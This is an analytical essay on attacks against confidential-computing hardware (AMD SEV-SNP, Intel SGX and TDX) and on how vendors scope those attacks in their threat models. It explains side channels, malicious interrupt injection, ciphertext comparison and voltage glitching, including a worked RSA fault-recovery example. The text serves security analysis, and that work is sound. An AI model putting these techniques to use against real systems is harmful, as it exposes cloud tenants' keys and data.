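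These results contradict AMD's 2020 reason for excluding performance counters from its threat model, which was that they reveal the code and not the data. AMD's *Performance Counter Side Channel* (2024) states that no version of SEV protects the counters, advises developers to avoid secret-dependent branches and data accesses, and announces counter virtualization for products starting with Zen 5.

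One of the researchers told SecurityWeek that attacks from an untrusted hypervisor are "exactly what technologies like AMD SEV or Intel TDX are trying to prevent". That accurately describes the products' purpose, but it does not show that AMD ever promised to protect the counters. Gast and colleagues' stronger objection is that making an entire virtual machine constant-time would require checking an enormous amount of code and would slow the machine drastically.

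AMD strongly recommends full disk encryption for its guests. Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues used SEV-Step to extract the key of a disk encrypted with LUKS2, a common Linux format, from an SEV-SNP guest in a single run of the victim code. A tenant who followed AMD's recommendation with standard software would have had no reason to examine that code for side channels.

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that AMD answered in February 2026, examines programs that process personal data. Such programs often have no single key to steal, so the paper measures how much a leak improves an attacker's chance of guessing a person's data. If 20 per cent of all visits go to one website, an attacker who always guesses that site is right 20 per cent of the time without any leak, so only the improvement over 20 per cent counts as the attacker's success.

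Their toolkit records page accesses and cache activity, and optionally counters and ciphertexts, then uses statistics and machine learning to find patterns that depend on the data. They tested a database that should hide which entry a user requests, a system that finds common entries among many users' private data, and a service that runs small programs supplied by outsiders. All three leaked information, and in the third, a malicious program deliberately varied its behaviour to send data to a cooperating hypervisor at 497 kilobits per second. The operator cannot expect an attacker to write constant-time code, so it has to contain the program in some other way.

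Zhang and colleagues also used the toolkit to find lower-overhead defences for particular programs. For the system that finds common entries, they proposed a partial defence based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what an observer can learn about any one person. The maintainers of all three open-source projects acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protection. Developers can reduce these leaks, but each program needs specialist analysis.

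### CIPHERLEAKS and code that follows the advice

Constant-time code can still write different values to memory depending on a secret. Programmers often replace a branch with a calculation such as

a(new) = a ⊕ (m ∧ (a ⊕ b))

where m is all zeros if the secret bit is zero and all ones if it is one, and ∧ keeps only the bits that are one in both values. The processor executes the same instructions and writes to the same address in both cases. When the bit is zero, a keeps its value. When the bit is one, a takes the value of b.

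Deterministic encryption makes this difference visible, because the ciphertext at that address changes only if the value does. A host that can read the ciphertext can therefore learn the secret bit without decrypting it. Wichelmann and colleagues describe constant-time code as particularly vulnerable to this attack, because it often writes one of only a few possible values to the same address repeatedly.

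CIPHERLEAKS, an attack published in 2021, used this weakness to break constant-time cryptographic code. It relied on the way SEV-ES saved guest registers in memory, encrypting them in blocks of two 64-bit registers. Gast and colleagues explain that the hypervisor could see which blocks had changed and sometimes recover the values. AMD treated this as a flaw in its product and added a nonce, a value that changes the encryption each time the processor saves the registers. Tenable's *CVE-2020-12966* (2022) describes a flaw of this kind in both SEV-ES and SEV-SNP that leaks guest data to a malicious hypervisor.

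The nonce protects the saved registers but not the rest of the guest's memory. AMD published coding guidance for protecting that memory, which Zhang and colleagues say makes constant-time code even harder to write. Developers can combine each value with a fresh random mask before writing it, store a changing counter beside it, or move it to a new address with every write. Wichelmann and colleagues say all three methods require extensive changes to a program and extra record-keeping.

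Even a careful developer can easily miss a side channel. SNPeek tested a version of its private database with constant-time oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which item a program reads by making its memory accesses look the same for every request. The database still leaked through the ciphertexts on SEV-SNP.

The vendors' argument fails here because the program followed their standing advice and still leaked. The leak came from AMD's choice of deterministic encryption and its decision to let the hypervisor read the ciphertext. In the 2020 white paper, AMD said such reads need no ownership check because "data confidentiality is already protected via the AES memory encryption". In its 2026 reply to SNPeek, AMD said all the paper's techniques, including the ciphertext attack, were out of scope under the published threat model.

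Under the test for narrowing, this counts as reading an old exclusion more widely. The 2020 text excludes side channels on "CPU data structures", an odd description of encrypted data in main memory. AMD can argue that it promised only to stop the hypervisor from reading plaintext directly, whereas a ciphertext attack infers it. But AMD also said that hypervisor reads were safe because of encryption, and a customer could reasonably take that as a claim about this channel. AMD withdrew that claim for its older processors while introducing a hardware defence on newer ones.

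### What the vendors repaired in hardware

Vendors fix some leaks themselves. Foreshadow, published in 2018, exploited transient execution, in which a processor runs instructions early and discards any results it does not need. The attack could read an enclave's secrets from the processor's cache even if the enclave's code was constant-time. Intel fixed the flaw with microcode updates. This fits the vendors' argument, because the leak did not come from secret-dependent code and enclave developers could not have removed it.

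AEX-Notify is harder to reconcile with the argument, because Intel developed this defence against single-stepping with academic researchers years after it had told SGX developers to handle side channels themselves. After an interrupt, an enclave that uses AEX-Notify first runs a short routine that loads whatever its next instruction needs. That instruction then finishes so quickly that the host can no longer reliably interrupt the enclave after exactly one instruction. A random delay should also prevent the host from telling whether an interrupt arrived during the routine or during the program itself.

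*AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) showed that a host can still count instructions approximately. Two threads that share a processor core slow each other down, so a thread the attacker controls can detect whether the enclave is in the protective routine. The attacker then no longer has to interrupt every instruction. One method averages many runs to recover a secret that stays the same. The other makes a longer branch produce more interrupts in a single run, and it leaked an ECDSA private key. The researchers notified Intel when they submitted the paper.

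Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues also defeated Intel's repaired TDX defence. In *TDXploit*, they found that version 1.5.06 stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time, then introduced a new one. According to the abstract, the new attack exploits a fundamental flaw in the defence and has a success rate above 99.99 per cent.

On Zen 5, AMD offers Ciphertext Hiding against attacks like CIPHERLEAKS, and counter virtualization to protect a guest's performance counters from the hypervisor.

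| What the host observes | Does constant-time code protect the secret data? | Hardware or firmware defence |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | Yes | None that closes the channel in SEV-SNP or TDX |
| Shared caches | Yes | None that closes the channel in SEV-SNP or TDX |
| Single steps | Yes | AEX-Notify in SGX and a check in the TDX module; researchers have bypassed both |
| Performance counters | Yes, if the code also avoids operations such as division on secret values | Counter virtualization, from Zen 5 |
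| Ciphertext in memory | No | TDX blocks reads by the host's software; AMD offers Ciphertext Hiding from Zen 5 |

Constant-time code protects the data, but the host can still follow which instructions run. Wichelmann and colleagues point out that this matters when the algorithm is secret. Hiding it as well requires heavier obfuscation, which slows the program considerably.

A vendor can add a hardware defence later as a second layer of protection, and still expect careful code, without conceding that developers were unable to prevent the leaks themselves. Intel means this when it calls the TDX check "defense-in-depth". AMD can also say that it raised the possibility of better protection against fingerprinting in 2020, four years before CounterSEVeillance.

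By adding Ciphertext Hiding, AMD effectively conceded that it could not reasonably leave this side channel to developers. Those who followed the constant-time advice were still exposed, and the extra precautions were too laborious for most software. Intel has accepted part of the responsibility for single-stepping. It assigned a CVE identifier when researchers bypassed its single-stepping check in TDX, but it left StumbleStepping, which reveals similar information, to application developers. Intel therefore took responsibility for the mechanism it had built, but not for the leak that the mechanism was meant to reduce.

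Most of the leaks in CounterSEVeillance came from code that constant-time rules would have forbidden, so AMD can still blame the software. But one change to the platform, such as counter virtualization, can protect every program on it. TU Graz noted that cloud providers could in theory switch the performance counters off, but rely on them to monitor their systems. *TEEcorrelate* (2025) proposes giving the host readings that remain accurate enough for accounting and load balancing. In its tests, attacks that had taken between 0.58 and 429 seconds would have taken between one day and more than two years. The defence's estimated slowdown was below 0.09 per cent, which makes it a better option than asking thousands of developers to rewrite their programs.

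A tenant on a Zen 5 server cannot assume that Ciphertext Hiding or counter virtualization is active. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, supported neither when Zhang and colleagues revised their paper in December 2025.

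## Interfaces that the host controls

A CVM cannot run without its host. The host controls when the guest gets a processor core, supplies its memory, forwards signals from disks and network cards, and responds to many of its queries about the hardware. It also sets how much cache and memory bandwidth each tenant may use. Since the host may be hostile, the guest has to treat whatever it receives through these services as input from an attacker.

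*Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova (Intel) and Bilbao (AMD), describes what this means for Linux, the usual operating system inside a CVM. Linux traditionally trusted the machine it ran on and was designed to protect against attacks from programs and networks. In a CVM it must also protect against the host, which can reach it through device registers, shared memory, hypercalls (requests from the guest to the hypervisor) and injected interrupts.

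They distinguish malformed input, which exploits code that cannot handle it, from malicious input, which is well formed but chosen to do harm. For example, a host might give the guest a false time or predictable data for its random number generator. The timing of an event can also be an attack. They exclude denial of service, as TEE vendors do.

Reshetova and Bilbao define the guest kernel's attack surface as every interface to the host that the TEE's hardware and software do not protect, so Linux has to handle any that Intel and AMD leave unprotected. The definition does not settle how much Intel and AMD should protect, which became the subject of a dispute over two attacks in 2024.

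### Heckler and WeSee

An interrupt makes the processor stop its current work and run a handler, a routine that the operating system has registered for that type of event. A guest needs interrupts from timers and devices, so it cannot refuse them all. But interrupts with some of the 256 possible numbers should only originate inside the guest. Number 0 is for division errors, for example, and older 32-bit programs use number 128 to request a service from the Linux kernel.

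*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that the host could inject these interrupts too. When interrupt 128 arrives, the kernel treats it as a service request from the running program and writes the result into one of the program's registers. In the remote login program OpenSSH, that register briefly holds the result of the password check, where zero means failure. An injected interrupt replaces the zero with a nonzero error code, so OpenSSH accepts the wrong password. The same method worked on sudo, which gives administrator rights to users who enter a password.

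On SEV-SNP, a single injection broke into OpenSSH 44.7 per cent of the time on average and succeeded against sudo every time. On TDX, both attacks always succeeded. However, the researchers had added waiting loops to the victim programs, so these tests did not measure how hard the timing would be in practice.

SEV-SNP delivered all 256 interrupt numbers to the guest, and 12 of them affected running applications. Linux passes 11 of the 12 to programs as signals, such as the one that reports an arithmetic error. Some scientific programs respond to that signal by replacing the faulty value and continuing, so a host can corrupt their results by reporting errors that never happened. This worked on statistical and text analysis programs in C, Java and Julia. TDX hardware drops nearly all interrupts numbered below 31, which left only number 128 useful to an attacker. The attack's website, *Breaking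 Confidential VMs with Malicious Interrupts* (2024), lists all TDX and SEV-SNP processors as vulnerable.

The second attack exploits an exception that AMD created for its encrypted guests. Some instructions need the hypervisor's help, but the hypervisor cannot read the guest's registers. The processor raises a "VMM Communication Exception", or #VC, so that a handler in the guest can copy the necessary values into shared memory and copy the result back. Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) found in *WeSee* that the host could raise #VC itself and choose the reason given to the handler. The handler then copied data out of the guest, or the host's data into it, without a request from the guest.

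The researchers combined many such exceptions to read and write the guest kernel's memory. They extracted the keys that protected a web server's encrypted connections, disabled firewall rules and opened a shell with administrator rights. According to the attack's own website, *WeSee* (2024), every SEV-SNP processor is vulnerable.

### The processor or Linux

*Breaking Confidential VMs with Malicious Interrupts* reports that Intel and AMD acknowledged Heckler but concluded that it was a vulnerability in "third-party software implementations" of their products. AMD gave the same answer for WeSee. AMD (2024) titled its bulletin *Disrupting AMD SEV-SNP on Linux With Interrupts*, and SecurityWeek reported that AMD located the vulnerability in the Linux kernel's implementation of SEV-SNP. OSV's public vulnerability record for the false error signals, *CVE-2024-25743*, also begins by naming the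 Linux kernel. Schlüter's conference slides, *Heckler* (2024), give a different root cause: "Hypervisor can inject interrupts that should never be generated by it".

For TDX, the vendors' explanation is convincing. An external interrupt leaves a mark that the guest can check, and a 14-line patch stopped the attack by rejecting false interrupts numbered 128. The check added 460 processor cycles to a genuine request. Intel and the Linux developers adopted this approach.

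On SEV-SNP the same check is insufficient, because the host has a second way to inject interrupts that leaves no such mark. The guest would have to look at the program's previous instruction to see whether it had really requested a service. That is unreliable on x86 processors, where instructions vary in length and the same bytes can belong to different instructions. Linux instead disabled 32-bit requests by default in SEV guests, which makes them less compatible with older software. False arithmetic errors are even harder to detect, because the kernel would sometimes have to repeat a calculation to find out whether it had failed. The researchers knew of no fix for these errors on SEV-SNP when they published in April 2024.

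AMD's case is weaker for WeSee. AMD invented the exception and specified the protocol. The Linux handler followed that specification, including checks on the values that the host returned, but did not check whether the guest had caused the exception. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-25742* accurately describes this as missing validation in the guest, but AMD's hardware had also delivered a forged exception from the host, which AMD treats as hostile. A Linux patch stopped the attacks the researchers had demonstrated.

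AMD also pointed to hardware features that should prevent such attacks. With restricted injection, the host can inject only one new type of interrupt, which notifies the guest that other interrupts are waiting. The guest reads their numbers from a queue in shared memory and can ignore unwanted ones. With alternate injection, a small trusted module inside the guest receives the interrupts and passes them to the main operating system. Microsoft told the researchers that its Azure CVMs were not vulnerable because they used both modes.

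Most other tenants could not use these modes, because mainline Linux supported neither in April 2024. Its developers had resisted an earlier set of patches from Microsoft because a second doorbell arriving while the guest was handling the first could corrupt the guest's stack. *Heckler* also criticizes the modes for changing how interrupts arrive without requiring anyone to filter them. AMD's bulletin *Debug Exception Delivery in Secure Nested Paging*, rated low severity, describes a flaw that let a host suppress debugging events in guests that used restricted injection, one of the two modes.

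According to *Secure Interrupt Delivery*, a set of slides by AMD engineer Wang (2025), AMD had a working prototype of alternate injection for Linux by December 2025, but the patches were not yet in the main kernel. Wang cites the Heckler and WeSee vulnerabilities as the reason for the work and describes the solution as "a more restricted interface between VM and hypervisor", which is close to Schlüter's diagnosis.

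AMD never declared event-injection attacks by the hypervisor out of scope. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) describes a model in which a fully untrusted hypervisor can inject arbitrary events. But AMD relied on an optional defence that someone else had to implement, so a tenant running standard Linux had less protection than the threat model suggested. For some interrupts, no patch to Linux could provide the missing protection.

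### Cache and bandwidth controls

AMD answered differently in May 2026, when researchers from Graz University of Technology, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and two Fraunhofer institutes reported attacks through the company's quality-of-service features. Cloud providers use these features to stop one tenant from slowing down the others. The host can limit a tenant's cache share or memory bandwidth, measure the tenant's use of both, and reserve separate parts of the cache for code and data.

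Each control could help an attacker spy on the guest. If the host shrinks the guest's share of the cache, the guest fetches data from memory more often, so its memory traffic reveals more about what it is doing. The usage measurements also rise and fall with the guest's work, like the performance counters that CounterSEVeillance exploited.

In its bulletin, AMD-SB-3035, AMD confirms that a malicious hypervisor could use these features for side-channel attacks on SEV-SNP guests. The bulletin does not list affected processors, describe what the researchers recovered, or include a CVE identifier or firmware update. AMD calls all the techniques "out-of-scope behaviors" under its published threat model and recommends constant-time algorithms.

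AMD's 2020 exclusion of cache attacks and performance counters covers most of this. It less clearly covers memory bandwidth, but AMD had never claimed to hide that, so the answer does not meet the definition of a narrowing. The stronger, practical complaint is that AMD gives tenants no way to check how the host has set these controls, which only help the provider share a server fairly and, unlike interrupts, are not essential to a guest.

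### RMPocalypse and the page-ownership table

SEV-SNP records page ownership in the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which is too large to keep on the chip. The table is stored in ordinary memory, and its entries mark the pages it occupies as off limits to the hypervisor. This protection works only once the table exists, so AMD uses a temporary barrier to keep the host's cores away from that region while the Secure Processor fills in the table.

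*RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited a gap between the two protections. The temporary barrier blocks writes when they reach the memory controller, but a core can still hold a changed copy of the data in its cache. The table's checks apply before a write enters the cache. A write already in the cache when AMD switched from the barrier to the table therefore bypassed both protections and could reach memory after the set-up was complete.

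Overwriting eight bytes was enough to compromise the whole table. The host could then alter a guest's protected records, and the researchers used this to forge attestation, enable a debugging mode, run their own code in the guest and restore old register contents. They reported a 100 per cent success rate and confirmed the attack on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, which were all the generations with SEV-SNP at the time.

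The researchers informed AMD in February 2025, and AMD published the flaw as CVE-2025-0033 in October. AMD's description, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, attributes the flaw to improper access control within SEV-SNP. According to the *Security Center* of MiTAC Computing, a server maker, AMD found that a race condition during initialization caused the flaw and said it had released mitigations. AMD mentioned only a potential loss of memory integrity, but the researchers had also read encrypted guest memory, so a customer who read only AMD's text would have underestimated the damage.

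AMD could hardly have blamed developers or called the attack out of scope, because the faulty step was AMD's own, no guest was running yet to defend itself, and the attack defeated the main protection that SEV-SNP had added to SEV.

Even after the repair, the set-up step depends on parts of the machine that the host can influence. The Fabricked attack exploits a flaw in how the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects cores, memory and devices, routes memory accesses. AMD issued firmware fixes for this flaw in 2026. The attack gave a malicious host full read and write access to guest memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

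*Mior* (2026) corrupts the routing differently, by redirecting the Secure Processor's reads and writes from memory to a device the attacker controls. The device returns values that pass the initialization checks, while critical protections in the real memory remain uninitialized. The host can then read and change guest memory or forge attestation reports. A related attack, *Staleus*, does not apply to Intel TDX, which has no comparable separate processor as its root of trust.

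### Heracles

The host also chooses where a guest's data sits in physical memory. In ordinary clouds this lets it rearrange memory or free up space while guests run. SEV-SNP's encryption depends on the physical address, so the hardware has to re-encrypt a page whenever the host moves it.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used this to test guesses about a guest's data. The address mask normally prevents comparisons between data at different addresses. But if the host can have both the secret and a guess encrypted at the same address, it can compare the ciphertexts, and a match confirms the guess.

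A block has 16 bytes, or 2¹²⁸ possible values, so guessing a completely unknown block is infeasible. But if 15 of the bytes are known, the last one has only 256 possible values. The researchers used the victim's own memory accesses to guess single bytes instead of whole blocks. They leaked kernel memory, cryptographic keys and user passwords, and took over a web session.

Heracles is more active than CIPHERLEAKS because it makes the hardware produce the ciphertexts it needs to compare, but AMD still groups attacks of this family together. AMD's *SEV Ciphertext Side Channel Attacks* responds to two research groups, one of them behind an attack called Relocate + Vote. It describes ways a malicious hypervisor could carry out "a side channel attack" on a running SEV-SNP guest.

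That label puts Heracles closest to the attacks AMD considers out of scope, since AMD excluded ciphertext attacks when it replied to SNPeek. Heracles also depends on reading ciphertexts, which Ciphertext Hiding prevents on Zen 5 processors where it is active. Customers with new processors therefore get a hardware fix, while the attack remains out of scope for everyone else. Guest software can do little to stop it. A developer can avoid branches that depend on a password, but the password still has to be somewhere in memory, and the host can choose where.

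### What a guest could do without

Most of the attacks used powers that the host did not need for running a guest. The cases therefore only partly support a defense that vendors and cloud providers might offer for these weaknesses, that nobody can fully secure such interfaces because the host needs them.

| Host's power | Does a guest need it? | Possible restriction | What attestation can show |
|---|---|---|---|
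| Injecting interrupts | Yes for timers and devices, no for errors and system calls | Filtering by the hardware or by a trusted module in the guest | Whether the guest started with a kernel that contains the fixes |
| Cache and bandwidth controls | No | Processor disables them for CVMs | AMD's bulletin gives no value to check |
| Starting the set-up of the ownership table | Yes | Firmware that checks caches and routing | Firmware version |
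| Moving memory and reading ciphertext | It needs memory, but the host need not move it or read it | Ciphertext Hiding | Whether Ciphertext Hiding is active |
| Scheduling | Yes | Limits on very short interruptions | Nothing about later scheduling |

Vendors have removed some of the host's powers entirely. Intel let firmware lock the software voltage interface after researchers used it to attack SGX. AMD's Secure TSC gives a guest a clock that the host should not be able to falsify, which addresses one of the threats Reshetova and Bilbao list. A firmware bug could once give the guest the wrong time, but AMD fixed it and published the version numbers to look for in attestation.

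StackWarp exploits a processor setting that hosts could change, though no guest needed them to. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a host could change the configuration of the processor's pipeline and so corrupt a guest's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data and return addresses. The flaw affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. CISPA, whose researchers discovered it, lists successful attacks on OpenSSH, sudo and RSA keys. AMD assigned the flaw a CVE identifier and released microcode to fix it.

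Restricting an interface usually reduces performance. Filtering interrupts in a separate module requires extra switches between that module and the main operating system. Schlüter and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar arrangement in which the throughput of databases and web servers fell by 57 to 85 per cent, and they expected filtering to slow guests further. Filtering in the processor, as TDX already does for low-numbered interrupts, avoids most of this overhead. AMD's planned Secure AVIC would let the guest give the hardware a list of interrupts to accept.

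Attestation helps when a protection is fixed at launch or tied to a firmware version. After Google researchers found that an attacker could load malicious microcode, AMD released an update and let guests check for the mitigation through attestation. Attestation is much less useful for settings that the host can change at any time. A report that the cache controls were off at launch would not show that they were still off an hour later, unless the hardware also locked them.

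Paradžik and colleagues built a mathematical model of SEV-SNP's software interface and used an automated prover to search for sequences of permitted commands that break its guarantees. They found that a cloud provider could convince a relying party that a guest was on a machine with secure, current firmware when it was not. The weakness is that messages between a guest and the Secure Processor are not tied to a particular machine. The researchers did not try the attack on real hardware, but they proposed small changes that would let the relying party detect when a guest has moved to a vulnerable machine.

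## Voltage glitching through software and through wires

Glitching means briefly disturbing a chip's voltage or clock to make it compute wrongly. A modern Intel processor draws its power from a voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard, and sends the regulator requests for more or less voltage. Privileged software could influence those requests until Intel locked the software voltage interface. Someone with access to the board can still send the regulator false requests. Intel declared this hardware attack out of scope, although it causes the same errors as the software attack.

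### How a low voltage produces a wrong answer

The power that a processor uses while switching its transistors follows

P ∝ f · V²

where f is the clock frequency and V is the supply voltage. A voltage 10 per cent lower saves about 19 per cent of that power, so manufacturers have narrowed the margin between the normal voltage and the lowest one at which the chip works. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. In each clock cycle, signals pass through a chain of transistors and have to settle before the next tick. If the voltage drops slightly too far, the processor stores a result before the slowest signals have arrived. If it drops further, the machine crashes.

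Murdock, Oswald and colleagues found in *Plundervolt* that some Intel processors made errors before they crashed. Multiplications failed but additions and shifts did not, probably because multiplications use longer chains of transistors. One test program in an SGX enclave multiplied the same two numbers in a loop that could end only if the answer changed, and the loop ended with one bit of the answer wrong.

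SGX's memory protection does not catch such an error because the glitch corrupts the result inside the processor package, before the encryption engine protects it.

An attacker can sometimes calculate a secret key from a single wrong result. In the signature scheme RSA, the public key contains a number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, most software computes a signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then combines the halves. Suppose a glitch spoils only the half modulo p. The faulty signature y′ still agrees with the correct signature y modulo q, so their difference is a multiple of q but not of p, and

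q = gcd(y − y′, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For example, let p = 11 and q = 13, so n = 143. If the correct signature is 50 and the faulty one is 24, the difference is 26, and the greatest common divisor of 26 and 143 is 13. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but a computer still finds the answer almost instantly. A variant of the method needs only the faulty signature, the message and the public key.

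Murdock and colleagues recovered a 2048-bit RSA key from an enclave this way, using one faulty result. Their first glitches corrupted both halves of the calculation and revealed nothing. They also recovered an AES key within minutes by comparing a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data.

A glitch can also get an attacker past a check. The researchers wrote an enclave that approved other enclaves only if their author was on a list. The program had no bug, but it multiplied to find the address of each list entry, and a glitch could make the product wrong. The program then read memory outside the enclave, where an attacker could supply a false entry.

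### Plundervolt and VoltPillager

Plundervolt used an undocumented register that let privileged software lower the voltage of Intel Core processors. The attack required administrator rights but no equipment or physical access, so an intruder who had taken over the operating system remotely could carry it out. *V0LTpwn* (2019) describes a similar attack, and *PMFault* (2023) lists a third, VoltJockey, under the same CVE identifier. In Dark Reading's *Intel Issues Fix for 'Plundervolt' SGX Flaw*, one of the Plundervolt researchers suggested that the exposed register was an oversight, as different groups at Intel developed SGX and power management.

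Intel accepted responsibility for the flaw. It rated the severity 7.9 out of 10, according to TechCentral.ie's *Remote hackers can modify CPU voltage to steal secrets from Intel SGX*. In a public statement reproduced by The Hacker News (2019), Intel described the repair as "locking voltage to the default settings". The affected products included five generations of Core processors and some Xeon E models.

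The repair combined updated motherboard firmware, which disabled the voltage interface, with new microcode, which reported in attestation whether the interface was off. A relying party could then refuse a machine whose owner had left the interface on. The attestation report mattered because not all motherboard makers followed Intel in disabling the interface. When another team later installed the newest firmware on its three main test machines, two still allowed software to lower the voltage.

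Murdock and colleagues had considered a less drastic fix that would allow only safe voltages. But processors of the same model failed at different voltages, and the safe limit also depended on clock frequency and temperature. Intel would have had to test every chip at every frequency, and even then the limit could change as the chip aged.

They also warned that the fix might not address the root cause, because the link between the processor and the regulator appeared to have no authentication. They wrote that attackers with physical access "are also within Intel SGX's threat model".

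Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020), three of whom had worked on Plundervolt, tested that warning in *VoltPillager*. They built a device for about $30 from a common microcontroller board and connected it to the link with two wires. The regulator accepted its commands as if they came from the processor. The device repeated the earlier attacks on machines with Intel's repair in place, because it didn't use the interface that Intel had closed. They recovered keys from enclaves that used the mbed TLS library and from a sample program that Microsoft distributes for enclave developers. An earlier physical attack on SGX, which recorded traffic on the memory bus, had needed an analyser costing $170,000.

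They also discovered a new kind of error, in which the processor briefly delays a write to memory. In one test, an enclave was supposed to reduce any length above 4 to 4 before using it. The attacker supplied a length of 7, but the check apparently read the old value because the new one had not yet arrived. The program then used 7 and wrote beyond the permitted range. Chen and colleagues first saw this error when they lowered the voltage with their device, and later reproduced it by lowering the voltage from software on a laptop without Intel's fix.

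The researchers reported the attack to Intel in March 2020. Intel replied in May that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" to compromise SGX was outside the threat model, and that it had not designed the Plundervolt patches to stop hardware attacks. It planned no further action and did not ask the researchers to delay publication.

### Whether Intel narrowed SGX

Intel's wording is hard to reconcile with SGX's original design. Gueron's memory encryption engine was meant to resist an attacker on the memory bus, and reaching that bus on most computers requires opening the case. A voltage regulator is outside the processor chip, and Schwarz and Gruss described SGX's threat model as allowing physical attacks on devices outside the chip.

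But Gueron promised to protect data in memory. He did not promise that the processor would calculate correctly on a faulty power supply, so Intel could have excluded fault injection without contradicting him. Instead, it gave a reason that excludes everyone who opens the case, including the attackers it had built the engine to stop. Under the test for narrowing, Intel read an old boundary more widely, because it withdrew no clear promise about voltage but gave a reason broader than its earlier claims allow.

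Customers had reason to expect more protection, partly because of statements by companies other than Intel. Chen and colleagues quote Microsoft's claim that SGX protects data from "malicious and insider threats", and a statement by Fortanix, which sells software for SGX, that customers need not trust the infrastructure provider with access to their applications. Neither company can extend Intel's threat model, so buyers who relied on these statements had no matching claim from Intel.

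The position was clearer for TDX. In their 2023 summary, Cheng and colleagues include bus probing in the threat model but exclude fault injection and power glitches. Customers could have known of that exclusion as early as the first generation of TDX servers.

### AMD's Secure Processor

An attacker who glitches an enclave has to corrupt the right calculation without crashing the machine. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) glitched an easier target in AMD's servers, the Secure Processor, which manages the guests' memory keys and signs attestation reports.

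When the server starts, the Secure Processor runs a short program from read-only memory (ROM) inside the chip. The program loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a value in the ROM. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of firmware. The researchers replaced the key with their own and lowered the voltage during the comparison. Occasionally the program accepted their key. The signature checks that followed still worked correctly, so they approved firmware that the researchers had signed.

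The equipment cost about $42. At the best settings, fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded, but each attempt took about three seconds and a failure only restarted the machine. A successful attack took an average of 13.5 minutes on a Zen 1 processor and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The researchers had to characterize each processor first, which took under four hours for the Zen 3 model. They noted that the controller would fit inside an ordinary server case.

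The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the generations that supported SEV at the time. On each, the researchers obtained the secret used to derive the chip's original endorsement key, which identifies the chip as a genuine AMD processor. On Zen 2, they also loaded modified SEV firmware that ignored a guest's ban on debugging, so the host could decrypt the guest's memory. The guest's measurement stayed the same, and the guest's owner would have seen a valid attestation report.

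Zen 3 introduced the signing key that depends on firmware versions, which AMD intended as a way to recover from stolen keys. For each component's version number v, the chip uses a chain of secrets

s(v − 1) = SHA384(s(v))

that starts at s(255). Firmware with version 10 receives s(10). It can compute s(9) by hashing, but it cannot work backwards to s(11). The weakness is that the ROM program reads the version number from the firmware file. The researchers, who could now sign their own file, gave it version 255 and received the secret at the top of the chain. From there they could derive the chip's signing key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD had not yet written. Whoever holds these secrets can forge the chip's reports on other machines without touching them.

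AMD acknowledged the findings to the researchers but "refrained from providing an official statement", so customers had no stated exclusion to compare with its earlier claims. In October 2021, about two months after the paper appeared, AMD repeated its claim that SEV protects guests from malicious administrators. An administrator with physical access could still get at a guest's data on the three generations the researchers had tested.

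### Code that nobody can update

Firmware updates could not remove the weakness from those processors. The ROM program runs first and verifies the firmware that loads after it, so AMD made it impossible to change, to prevent an attacker from rewriting it with a false update. Adding a check to later firmware would not help, because the attacker would already have replaced that firmware.

Buhren and Krachenfels proposed defences for future chips. Circuits could detect sudden voltage drops, as they do in smartcards. The ROM program could repeat its comparison, so that one glitch would no longer be enough. AMD could also derive the signing key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive a different secret, which could not be used to forge reports from genuine firmware. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the key,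 and machines could no longer report an older version than the one they run.

AMD had the chance to add such defences in Zen 4 and Zen 5, since each generation uses new silicon. The 2021 experiments cannot show whether it did, and neither can a later firmware version, because the relevant code is in the ROM. Someone choosing a server should therefore treat resistance to glitching on the newer chips as unproven, and ask AMD which of these defences the chips contain.

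### Does the route decide, or the remedy?

The vendors say that whether an attack is in scope depends on the attacker's route, such as software or wires. This is sensible because someone who finds a software attack can use it on thousands of machines from anywhere, while an attacker with wires has to get past a data centre's physical security and reach each board.

Physical attacks are also harder to prevent. Chen and colleagues considered and rejected authenticating the commands to the regulator, because an attacker could replace the regulator or power the processor from a different supply. The voltage readings available on Intel's processors update about a thousand times a second, too slowly to detect a glitch that lasts a few hundredths of a millisecond. Dedicated sensors would be faster, but Buhren and Krachenfels point out that electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without interfering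 with the power supply.

These arguments are weaker for AMD's Secure Processor than for a general-purpose core. Repeating a single comparison at start-up would cause no noticeable delay, whereas a server processor that repeated every calculation would waste much of its capacity. The distance argument is weaker because an attacker can buy a processor and extract the signing secret from it far from any guarded data centre.

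Whether an attack goes through software or through wires also doesn't predict whether the vendor will fix it. The table lists the attacks described here and two more cases from AMD's record.

| Attack | Route | Can an update stop it on older chips? | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt | Software | Yes | Flaw in the product; repaired |
| VoltPillager | Wires on the board | No complete fix known | Out of scope; no repair |
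| Glitch of AMD's Secure Processor | Wires on the board | No | No official statement |
| *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* | Physical access, according to AMD | Yes | Out of scope, but repaired |
| Hypervisor reads a guest's ciphertext | Software | No | Out of scope; hardware defence from Zen 5 |

The attack route alone doesn't determine what AMD considers in scope. AMD excluded the ciphertext attack even though it needs only a hostile hypervisor, and can argue that it did so because the attack is a side channel, whatever the route. AMD also called the physical attack on its firmware out of scope, but still issued a fix. In these cases, the label depends on the route and the kind of attack, while the decision to issue a fix depends on what an update can change. The boundary therefore reflects partly a reasonable choice about attackers and partly what the vendor can still fix.

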